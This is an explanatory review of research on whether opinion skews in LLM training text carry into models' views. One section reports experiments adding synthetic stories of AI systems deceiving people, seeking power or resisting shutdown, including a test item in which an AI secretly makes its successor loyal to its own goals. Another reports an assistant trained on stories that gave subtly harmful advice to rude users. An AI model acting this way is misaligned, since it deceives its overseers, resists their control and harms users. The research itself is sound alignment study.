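Ceron and colleagues found 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in their sample of Dolma 3. Judging whether the corpus is biased requires comparing that ratio with the public's views, which vary a lot from issue to issue. In a US survey about Supreme Court rulings, 83% of people agreed that employers may not fire workers for being gay. A corpus that matched public opinion would have about five left-leaning documents on this question for every right-leaning one. But 79% agreed with the ruling that allowed execution by lethal injection, so a matching corpus would have nearly four right-leaning documents on that question for every left-leaning one.

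### Why a tester needs all three

Let $C$ be the share of the corpus's opinionated text that supports some policy, $P$ the share of the public that does, and $M$ the share of the model's answers that do. Then:

$$M - P = (C - P) + (M - C)$$

The left side is the model's distance from the public. On the right, the first term is the corpus's skew, and the second is the change between the corpus and the model's answers. These invented figures show why two measurements aren't enough.

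| Corpus | Public | Model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 65% | The corpus has a skew, and the model shares it |
| 65% | 65% | 65% | Neither has a skew relative to this public |
| 50% | 50% | 65% | The model's skew came from something other than the balance of the corpus |
| 65% | 50% | 50% | The corpus has a skew, but the model doesn't show it |

A tester who measured only the model and the public would find the same 15-point gap in the first and third rows, and a tester who measured only the corpus and the model would find an exact match in the first and second rows.

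The three percentages also count different things: documents, people and repeated answers from one model. If 60% of documents favour one answer, a model that always gives the more common answer will give it 100% of the time. Researchers therefore often check, across many questions, whether the model is more favourable where the corpus is more favourable. They usually measure this with a correlation, which ignores differences in level. If 60%, 50% and 40% of the public support three policies, and a model supports them in 90%, 80% and 70% of its answers, the correlation is 1 despite a 30-point gap on every policy.

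### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

The survey figures above come from *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025), which has all three measurements for 32 Supreme Court cases:

- For the public, it uses an existing survey in which 1,500 to 2,158 Americans per case said whether they agreed with the Court.
- For the models, the researchers put each case to eight of them, including GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and two versions of OLMo. They used six wordings and took five answers to each, which gives 30 answers per case.
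- For the text, they searched five corpora for documents about each case. Llama 3 70B then scored each document from 1 (strongly against the ruling) to 5 (strongly for it), and they averaged the scores.

The two OLMo models, trained on the Dolma corpus, correlated with Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57 but had no significant correlation with the public. These are the cleanest results, because for the other models the researchers had only an approximate version of the training corpus, or none at all. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's training data, but GPT-4o also matched Dolma and two other corpora significantly better than it matched the survey groups.

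Two models were exceptions. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with any of the corpora listed as its training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that its non-English text may contain different views. T0 correlated significantly only with the public.

Llama 3 70B's correlation with the RedPajama corpus (0.53) was not significantly higher than its correlation with Democrats (0.48). The researchers checked such comparisons with a Williams test, which allows for both correlations using the same model answers. With 32 cases, the test can detect only large gaps. If a corpus and a survey correlate with each other at 0.3, for example, a model's correlation of 0.63 with the corpus is significantly higher only when its correlation with the survey is below about 0.27.

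The most direct test of whether the corpus is biased is to compare it with the public. Xu and colleagues report that the corpora resemble one another but differ from the survey respondents. The correlation between Dolma's average scores and the public's answers, calculated from the figures in their appendices, is close to zero.

| What the Court decided | Public agreeing | Democrats | Republicans | Dolma's average score (1 to 5) |
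|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers may not fire workers for being gay | 83% | 90% | 75% | 4.75 |
| A state may not require abortion doctors to have hospital admitting privileges | 57% | 74% | 37% | 3.60 |
| Execution by lethal injection is constitutional | 79% | 71% | 93% | 2.25 |
| State prosecutors may seek a president's tax records | 61% | 86% | 28% | 1.51 |

The first three rows look plausible for a corpus that leans left. The last is odd, because it would mean Dolma's documents strongly oppose letting prosecutors see Donald Trump's tax records. A coding mistake may explain this. The sample prompt in the paper asks how far a document supports letting governments ban handguns, which is the opposite of what the Court decided, and the paper doesn't mention reversing such scores. If the same mistake affected the models' answers but not the survey, it would make the models look close to the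 corpus and far from the public. The researchers may have handled this correctly, but anyone who reuses their method should first check the direction of every case.

### How good the corpus scores are

People also scored some of the documents to check Llama 3's labels. Xu and colleagues compared the scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two raters order the documents. The correlation was 0.68, on 80 documents according to the main text and 60 according to an appendix. Two people who both labelled the first 20 documents had a correlation of 0.76, so Llama 3 was not much worse than a second person. But rank correlation doesn't detect a constant bias, so the result would have been the same if Llama 3 had scored every document one point too high.

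Llama 3 70B was also one of the eight models tested. Any political lean it has could affect both its analysis of the corpus and its answers, and so raise the correlation between them.

The keyword search is a bigger weakness. For each case, the researchers used about two topic words and the names of the two sides, such as "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". People who write about the death penalty rarely name the parties to a lawsuit from 2008, so the search will have found mostly news reports and legal commentary. In Dolma, the search returned between 57 and 2,005 usable documents per case. Because of technical limits, the researchers also left out documents of 4,000 words or more, which cut the matching documents for the handgun case from 5,903 to 1,570.

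They tested whether the scores were robust by dropping a random fifth of the documents 100 times. The averages hardly changed, so the result didn't depend on a few documents. The test doesn't check the choice of keywords, because every remaining document came from the same search.

The survey is also older than the models. The public gave its views on ten of the cases in 2010, ten in 2020 and twelve in 2021, while the researchers collected GPT-4o's answers in November 2024. Some of the gap between the models and the public may be due to changes in public opinion.

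### Eight policy issues

Ceron and colleagues avoided the keyword problem by drawing random documents, but they had no survey of the public. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they compared three families of open models with the models' training data. They measured the models' views with 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. Each model responded to each statement 2,160 times, across 72 wordings. The researchers combined the responses into one score for each of eight policy issues, from −1 (always opposed) to 1 (always in favour).

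| Model | Its training data | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation between data and model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, before post-training | Dolma 3 | 1.77 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, before post-training | Dolmino 3, a more filtered set for late pretraining | 1.66 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 2.27 | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 2.55 | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |
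| OLMo 3, after training on example answers | Those examples | 6.28 | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, after training on preference comparisons | Those comparisons | 4.46 | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, final version | The same comparisons | 4.46 | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |

The average correlation is 0.88, though five of the seven rows are versions of OLMo 3. The intervals are wide because each correlation rests on only eight data points, one per issue. The standard formula for a 95% interval around a correlation $r$ from $n$ points is:

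$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With $n = 8$, the true correlation behind an observed 0.88 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98, and a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant. Pythia's is 0.66. Ceron and colleagues attribute this to the many invalid answers from Pythia, a 2023 model that had no post-training and follows instructions poorly. Such answers add noise, which tends to lower a correlation. Pythia's true correlation could be as strong as the other models' or absent. For Xu and colleagues' correlation of 0.63, which is based on 32 points, the corresponding range is 0.36 to 0.80.

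The choice of issues also makes high correlations easy to get. These are the counts for RefinedWeb, with the score $(S-O)/(S+O)$ for each policy.

| Policy | Documents in support | Documents opposed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Expanded social welfare | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
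| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

The first four policies are left-leaning and all have positive scores, while the last four are right-leaning and all have negative scores. A hypothetical model that scored 1 on every left-leaning policy and −1 on every right-leaning one would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly higher than Falcon2's, even though its scores would not vary among policies on the same side. The high correlations therefore show that the models and the corpora both lean left across these issues, but they are much weaker evidence that a model picks up the corpus's balance on each issue.

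The study also can't show whether a model follows its own corpus or any corpus. The four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997. Because those two are so similar, Falcon2's correlation with the Pile has to lie between 0.84 and 0.91, although it didn't train on the Pile. Ceron and colleagues sensibly chose models with separate training data so that shared documents couldn't explain the results, but testing whether models follow their text also requires corpora that contain different views.

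The paper describes its correlations as "associative rather than causal" and says they don't show whether changing the data would change the model. Something else could push the results for both in the same direction. For example, the labeller, GPT-5.4 mini, might classify ambiguous documents as left-leaning. OLMo 3 already had the same pattern of views before any post-training, so post-training can't be the only source of that pattern.

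Ceron and colleagues also checked the skew by counting documents from well-known news outlets. Among documents from outlets with a political lean, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning ones, depending on the corpus. They say this check did not rely on the classifier, but they counted only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right. Their list had 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so a corpus with the same number of documents from each outlet would show 79%. The check therefore adds little evidence of a left skew in Dolmino 3 (80%) and somewhat more in RefinedWeb (86%).

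### A disagreement about post-training data

Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo's views and its post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. The two studies used different generations of OLMo and different data, but the main reason their results differ may be Xu and colleagues' small sample. Only 15 of their 32 cases had any matching documents in the first post-training dataset, and only 10 in the second. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.51 in the first or 0.63 in the second to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The high figures from Ceron and colleagues are also weak evidence because, as described above, almost any two left-leaning sources would correlate on their eight issues.

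### Differences between countries

Much more research compares models with national surveys than with their training text. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) put World Values Survey questions to one of OpenAI's GPT models 1,000 times each and compared the answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, the model resembled a nation less as that distance grew, with a correlation of −0.70.

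Resemblance also rose with log income per head (0.85) and with the share of people online (0.69). Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is training text written mostly by people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries, but they did not measure any text. If the share of people online were what mattered, it would probably predict resemblance better than income does. The model was also unlike every nation in some respects, so "American" is only a rough description of its answers.

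Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, came closer to measuring the text. They asked GPT-4o 94 questions from the survey in each of 21 languages, and told it to answer as a citizen of a country where people speak that language. The logarithm of the number of websites in a language accounted for 44% of the variance in GPT-4o's error rate and 72% of the variance in the older GPT-4-turbo's.

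With 21 data points, the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 72%. The weaker link in GPT-4o is also only partly an improvement, because GPT-4o made fewer errors than GPT-4-turbo in languages with little text but more in languages with a lot of text, especially American English.

An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the national average by at least half of that average. On a scale from 1 to 10, an answer is therefore wrong if it is one point away from an average of 2, but it has to be four points away from an average of 8. This makes countries with low averages seem harder to imitate. Kazemi and colleagues also left out Mandarin, which has many websites and had an unusually high error rate. Including it would probably have weakened the relationship.

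Even a perfect version of this study would measure how accurately a model describes what people in a country think, not whose values its answers reflect by default. A shortage of Hausa text could prevent a model from describing Hausa speakers' views accurately and still not push its own answers in any direction. Counting websites by language also misses speakers of other languages who write in English, which may be why GPT-4o did better than expected in Swahili and Hindi.

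### Wealth and the West

"WEIRD" combines five properties that tend to occur together. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues tried to separate them in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), using 47 survey questions and 64 countries and territories. For each question and country, they measured how much probability would have to move between answer options, and how far, to turn the model's distribution of answers into the country's. They then put all five properties into one regression.

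Wealth had the strongest association with a good fit (a standardised coefficient of −0.47, where negative means a smaller distance), followed by being Western (−0.32). The paper's p-values imply that both coefficients have standard errors of about 0.16, so the difference between them could easily be chance. The evidence that both matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that wealth matters more. Education, industry and democracy had no significant association of their own. Russia and the main East Asian countries fitted fairly well, which a simple contrast between the West and the rest would not predict.

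Qi and colleagues also tested whether internet use explained the pattern. Internet freedom, a rating of censorship and access, accounted for about a quarter of the association between wealth and fit. The share of people online did not explain a significant part of it, and the total number of internet users wasn't correlated with fit. Internet freedom is only a proxy for how much of a country's honest opinion reaches the training data, and it may be a poor one, since the East Asian and Russian group fitted well without especially high freedom. The researchers point out that internet freedom could also reflect where companies find the people who give feedback in post-training.

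They tested only GPT-3.5 Instruct, which was already old in 2025. They chose it because newer models refused more questions and put nearly all their probability on one answer.

### Results from 2026

There is less evidence on newer models, but the basic pattern persists. An often-cited study compared GPT models with national surveys and found them closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), telling later versions which country to represent improved the fit for 71% to 81% of countries. Even those later versions are no longer recent. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists the study's models as GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and reports that the study used only ten survey questions.

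*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares 840 responses from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini with World Values Survey answers from ten countries. The models responded to ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as marriage and work, for people in those countries. Their responses were more individualist than the survey answers by 0.76 points on the study's scale. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the responses were 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers. Responses about marriage and gender roles were especially individualist, while those about authority at work leaned collectivist.

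A shortage of text is unlikely to explain the Japanese result, because there is a lot of text in Japanese. The study attributes the result to the models reproducing a traditional stereotype of Japan, which they could plausibly have learned from outsiders' writing about the country. Advice also differs from a survey answer, since a counsellor may tell one unhappy person to follow her own wishes and still think that most people should put family first.

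Newer models also give too narrow a range of answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models asked to answer as a "typical person" give answers that place them among the Catholic countries of Europe, and that these answers vary much less than people's. If 45% of a country chooses one option and the other 55% are spread over three others, a model that always picks the first option will match the most common answer but miss the views of the other 55%.

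### Telling the text apart from other causes

Rich countries publish more web text than poor ones, but they also differ in ways that could affect how closely a model's answers match the public's, such as how well the questions are translated. In Kazemi and colleagues' study, a native speaker noticed that the Vietnamese version of an English item about mothers who work for pay asked about mothers who spend too much time working. A model's answers to such an item can differ from a population's because the two have in effect answered different questions.

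Comparing countries that share a language removes part of this problem. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses a suitable design, with 101 survey questions and four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its 13 combinations of language and country include English in Britain, Kenya and the United States, and Spanish in Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. If a model fits Britain better than Kenya, the amount of English text can't be the reason, because it is the same for both countries, but who wrote that text still could be.

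A tester with all three measurements can also ask whether the model follows the corpus once the public's views are held fixed. If $r_{MC}$, $r_{MP}$ and $r_{CP}$ are the correlations between model and corpus, model and public, and corpus and public, the remaining correlation between model and corpus is:

$$\frac{r_{MC} - r_{MP}\,r_{CP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MP}^2)(1-r_{CP}^2)}}$$

Suppose the model correlates with the corpus at 0.6 and with the public at 0.5, while the corpus and the public correlate at 0.8. After controlling for public opinion, the correlation between the model and the corpus is only 0.38, because much of their apparent match comes from opinions that the corpus and the public share. It would be 0.69 if the corpus and the public were uncorrelated. The most informative questions are therefore those on which the text and the public disagree, such as lethal injection in Xu and colleagues'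 data, and a tester should look for them before testing a model. Even then, a third factor could have shaped both the text and the model's answers, and researchers can rule that out only by changing the text and retraining the model.

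## Changing the pretraining text to see whether the model changes

Researchers can test whether the text causes correlations like those Ceron and colleagues found. They can make a second version of a corpus that differs in one part, train a model on each version in the same way, and ask both models the same questions. If the answers differ by more than they would between two models trained on identical text, the changed part caused the difference.

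When the changed part is a balance of opinion, one number describes the result. Let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be the shares of opinionated text that support a policy in the two versions, and $M_0$ and $M_1$ the shares of the two models' answers that do. The carry-over is then:

$$\gamma = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{C_1 - C_0}$$

If support in the text rises from 40% to 60% and support in the answers rises from 45% to 50%, $\gamma$ is 0.25. A value of 1 means that support in the answers rises or falls by the same number of percentage points as support in the text, and a negative value means that the two move in opposite directions.

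Comparing two existing models doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining text. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used the modern gpt-5.5 alongside Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1930. If the two disagree about the duties of wives, the cause could be the later text that Talkie wasn't trained on, or their differences in size and post-training. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that no available model differs from Talkie only in its cutoff date.

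### What each choice costs in certainty

| Choice | Cheaper option | What it costs in certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Continue training an existing model | The changed text comes last, which can exaggerate its effect |
| Model size | About a billion parameters | Small models answer questions poorly, and larger ones may react differently |
| Amount of changed text | A large, one-sided dose | An effect is possible, but a natural skew may not have one |
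| Test | Multiple-choice questions | Picking a letter may not predict longer answers or actions |
| Repetition | One run per version | Chance differences between runs can look like effects of the text |

Adding text makes one corpus longer, while replacing text also removes whatever was there before, so neither changes only one thing.

The cost of training a model for these experiments varies widely. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, needed about 20,000 processor-hours for each model of 6.9 billion parameters, which they price at $35,000. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models of about a billion parameters on far less text, in 12 hours on 16 processors. At the same hourly rate, that is about $340 each. A university could afford dozens of small models. For the largest models, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training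 Methods* (2026) is right that full sweeps over the make-up of a real pretraining corpus are far beyond what is feasible.

### Partisan text and continued training

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued training two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of similar size. Three collections came from news outlets and three from Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from each source. The researchers first removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, so that any effect would come from ordinary partisan writing.

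They measured the models with the political compass test, which turns reactions to 62 statements into a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and another program judged the response's stance.

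Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the largest shift the paper highlights, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. The Reddit average presumably lets opposite shifts cancel, because a 6-point shift in one of the three Reddit collections would bring the average of absolute shifts to at least 2. Training for longer, or on more partisan text, did not push the scores to the extremes.

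The skew also affected tasks that don't involve giving an opinion. Feng and colleagues trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation. The versions pretrained on left-leaning text were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, while those pretrained on right-leaning text did the opposite.

This is good evidence that partisan text can change a model that only predicts text. But neither model was an assistant, so the experiment couldn't show whether the shifts would remain after post-training. The test is also weak. Feng and colleagues mention criticisms of its scoring, vague statements and libertarian bias. Also, the word a model picks to fill a blank is closer to a guess about what a writer would say than to the model's own position.

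### Changing what the text says about AI

Tice and colleagues trained their models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM and another 50 billion of more selected text. They varied only the material about AI systems, in four versions:

- The ordinary version contained whatever the web says about AI.
- The filtered version left out pages that matched a blocklist, about 9% of the web text, and repeated other pages to fill the gap.
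- The "bad AI" version added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown.
- The "good AI" version added as many documents in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Tice and colleagues call actions like the second misaligned. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, they had other models write about 2,800 documents showing good behaviour in similar situations, and about as many showing bad behaviour. They had none written for the 1,503 textbook questions, to see whether the effect would spread to them.

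The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns give results on the article questions only, after identical post-training. Before post-training, the questions told the model that it was an AI, so the third column of figures is the closest match to the first.

| Text about AI | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | After, told it is an AI assistant | After, told it is helpful, honest and harmless |
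|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Bad AI added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Good AI added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

Adding good examples lowered the score by 35.5 points on the article questions and by nearly as much on the textbook ones. After post-training, the gap was 28.6 points (81% of the original) when the system prompt (a standing instruction) called the model an AI assistant, and 24.2 points (68%) when the prompt also called the model helpful, honest and harmless. Further training on coding and multiple-choice questions barely changed the scores.

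Bad examples spread through the whole corpus raised the score by 6 points before post-training, but after post-training that model chose fewer misaligned actions than the ordinary one. When Tice and colleagues added a tenth as much of this text in a final billion tokens of training, the score rose by 29 points, and 6 to 9 points of that remained after post-training. An experiment that only continues training an existing model, as Feng and colleagues' did, could therefore overstate the effect of spreading the same text through a corpus.

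Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and their error bars show variation across eight wordings of the prompt, not across training runs. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of 35 points but could explain one of 6. The documents and the test also cover the same narrow set of dilemmas, even for the textbook questions. Rewriting classic novels to include a kind and steadfast AI companion worked much less well. The good examples barely changed the models' scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. Post-training may have left the effects in place because it hardly touched the documents' subject. Most of it covered general skills such as chat, mathematics and coding, and its small safety portion dealt mainly with misuse, such as dangerous requests.

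The filtered model's lower score can't be credited to the missing negative stories alone, because the blocklist removed neutral pages about machine learning as well as stories about murderous robots. The ordinary model also had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position regardless of the answer's content, which pulls a score towards 50%. If it chose the first answer 60% of the time, the top of the range that Tice and colleagues report for most wordings, this bias would explain about 4 of the 14 points between the ordinary and filtered models.

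### From stories about AI to human values

*Alignment Pretraining* varied how the pretraining text depicts AI, not the distribution of human values in it. Every version contained nearly the same sermons, divorce forums and opinion columns. The paper shows that about 1% of the pretraining text can substantially change a model's answers, and that the change can survive later training. This refutes the general claim that pretraining text can't matter after post-training.

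This experiment doesn't show that a corpus in which 65% of writers support some policy will produce an assistant that supports it. The test told the model that it was an AI, and the added documents described what AIs do, so the model could apply them directly. A column in favour of easier divorce describes one columnist's opinion, which applies less directly to the model. The added documents were also consistent, whereas people who write about divorce disagree.

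*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tested something closer to a human value. It trained Llama 3.1 8B further on a few thousand synthetic documents that present concern for animals as good practice. In one comparison, half the documents said that AI systems naturally develop this concern, and the other half made the same case without mentioning AI. The model trained on the first half gave more compassionate answers. A value therefore seems to affect a model more when the text attributes it to AI, which is a reason to expect a weaker effect from ordinary human opinion.

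Their effect was also less durable. A model trained on documents about animals scored 77% on a test of 26 questions, and one trained on questions and answers about animals scored 40%. After 5,000 samples of ordinary post-training, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant. Both models had learned from pro-animal text, so the gap could have closed without either losing its pro-animal values.

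Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because they started from a model that already had post-training. But in their comparison of documents with and without AI, they started from a base model (one without post-training), and ordinary training on example answers still greatly reduced the scores. The amount of text seems a more likely explanation. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens of documents, while Tice and colleagues used 500 million even in their smallest version.

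### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

If a model reproduced the frequencies in its corpus, adding abuse would always make it more abusive. Li and colleagues tested this by keeping a fixed amount of C4, a heavily filtered corpus, and adding enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up 0% to 25% of the text. They trained two models on each mixture, had them continue thousands of prompts, and used Google's Perspective program to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. These are the scores on one of their two sets of prompts.

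| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preference comparisons | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the other model, but it was less toxic when both received any of the treatments. The benefit of steering began to shrink when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the pretraining data.

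Steering works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Researchers find a direction in these numbers that separates toxic text from other text, and push the activations away from the toxic end while the model writes. The difficulty is that a model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other:

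$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the one for informal speech, pushing toxicity down by 10 units also pushes informal speech down by 8. With an overlap of 0.3, informal speech falls by only 3. In tiny models trained on artificial sequences, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern was more entangled than the others, and that it became less entangled as they added examples of it. Their explanation is that a model that has read very little abuse stores it mixed up with other things, so suppressing the abuse affects them too.

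The main result holds after accounting for side effects. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave less toxicity than medium steering of the clean one (16.3 against 28.3) and did less damage to the model's general ability to predict text. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model considerably more than the clean one, so the 2.6 is less impressive than it looks. Steering also isn't post-training. Of the two post-training treatments, example answers gave a difference of less than 2 points, while preference comparisons gave a difference of 11.

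Tice and colleagues think the same process may explain why their "bad AI" model improved so much in post-training. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the same kind of text did lasting harm when it came at the end. In both experiments, post-training also worked at least roughly against the behaviour in question. Developers rarely train a model to be less supportive of easier divorce, so a skew on that subject might remain.

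### Representing a value and acting on it

A model represents a value if it can recognise and describe the value and continue text by people who hold it. It acts on the value if its answers as an assistant follow it. A model that can finish both a bishop's letter against divorce and a lawyer's article in favour of it represents both views, but we can't tell from that what it will say to a user who asks for advice.

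This distinction supports an argument that a skewed corpus may be harmless. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises one version, the persona selection model of Marks and others: a model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training draws out and refines one of them as the assistant. If $k$ is a kind of speaker, $c$ the context and $y$ an answer, then:

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_k p(k \mid c)\, p(y \mid k, c), \qquad p(k \mid c) \propto p(k)\, p(c \mid k)$$

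The frequency of each kind of speaker in the corpus enters through $p(k)$, but the context can outweigh it. Suppose 20% of the writers on some question approve of a practice, and post-training makes the model write in a manner 20 times as common among those who approve as among those who don't. The model will then approve $0.2 \times 20/(0.2 \times 20 + 0.8) \approx 83\%$ of the time. If the manner is equally common on both sides, the model will approve 20% of the time, reproducing the corpus's skew. If this argument is right, frequency matters most on questions where nothing about the assistant's character points to one side.

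The experiments are mostly consistent with this. Feng and colleagues' models had no assistant character, and training on partisan text shifted them. Li and colleagues' 4chan model represented toxicity better and, after treatment to reduce toxicity, showed less of it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* used artificial tasks with a correct and an incorrect variant. On an easy task, raising the incorrect variant's share of the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100% hardly changed how widely it spread after later training on a few incorrect examples. On a hard task, earlier exposure did matter.

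*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still be used to steer the model after post-training. It concludes that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only changes how strongly the model expresses it. The result shows that the representation lasts, but it is weaker evidence about how the model behaves without steering, because the researchers induced the traits themselves.

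*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against the hope that a model won't adopt the opinions of the humans it reads about. It trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories alone, and never did so when the user stayed polite. In other experiments, the assistant took on more from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, and more from characters at elite universities than from otherwise identical characters elsewhere.

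The model learned each story as its own reply to a request, which is closer to post-training than to pretraining on web text. But if pretraining works similarly, a corpus's overall balance of opinion is the wrong quantity to measure. Suppose 60% of all writers support a policy, but only 35% of those who write patient, well-informed advice do. The assistant might end up closer to 35%. A filter like DCLM's, which selects pages that read like GPT-4's answers, would also give those writers more weight.

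The argument is right that a skew in how often views appear in the training text need not carry over to the assistant's own views, but it doesn't rule this out. The persona selection model can fit nearly any result after the fact, because nobody measures $p(c \mid k)$ separately.

### An experiment on human opinion

No published experiment appears to have varied the balance of human opinion in a corpus from the start of pretraining and followed the effect through post-training. In a simple design, a researcher would pick ten questions that post-training seldom touches, such as inheritance or the care of elderly parents, and find pages that take a side on them. She would then build two corpora, one in which 70% of those pages favour one side and another in which 30% do, with the same number of pages on each question and the same mix of sources. She would train a model on each corpus and give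 both models the same post-training.

She should ask each model questions about what people think of inheritance and questions about what a particular user should do about her will. If the models differ only in what they say people think, the skew is represented in the model but doesn't affect its advice. If their advice to the user differs, the skew has affected that advice.

Detecting a small difference between versions takes many runs. If the scores of models trained on the same text vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, a researcher with three runs of each version can reliably detect only a gap of about 7 points. With ten runs of each, the researcher can detect a gap of about 4. At the prices above, six large models would cost $210,000 and twenty small ones about $7,000 before post-training. It makes sense to start with the small models if they can answer the questions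 at all.

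## What later training does to a skew

A skew that a model picks up in pretraining still has to get through post-training before any user meets it. At that stage developers may remove the skew, hide it or add another one, and they mostly use three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the next-token training on example answers, so the model learns to write what the examples contain.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.
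- In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable.

### Example answers bring stances with them

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through post-training. They adapted 550 test questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, from prompts by people in 75 countries. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

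The SFT experiments used two public datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains tasks and answers written by an older OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 points, with nearly all of the rise in the first 9% of training. Alpaca hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised support by 15 points.

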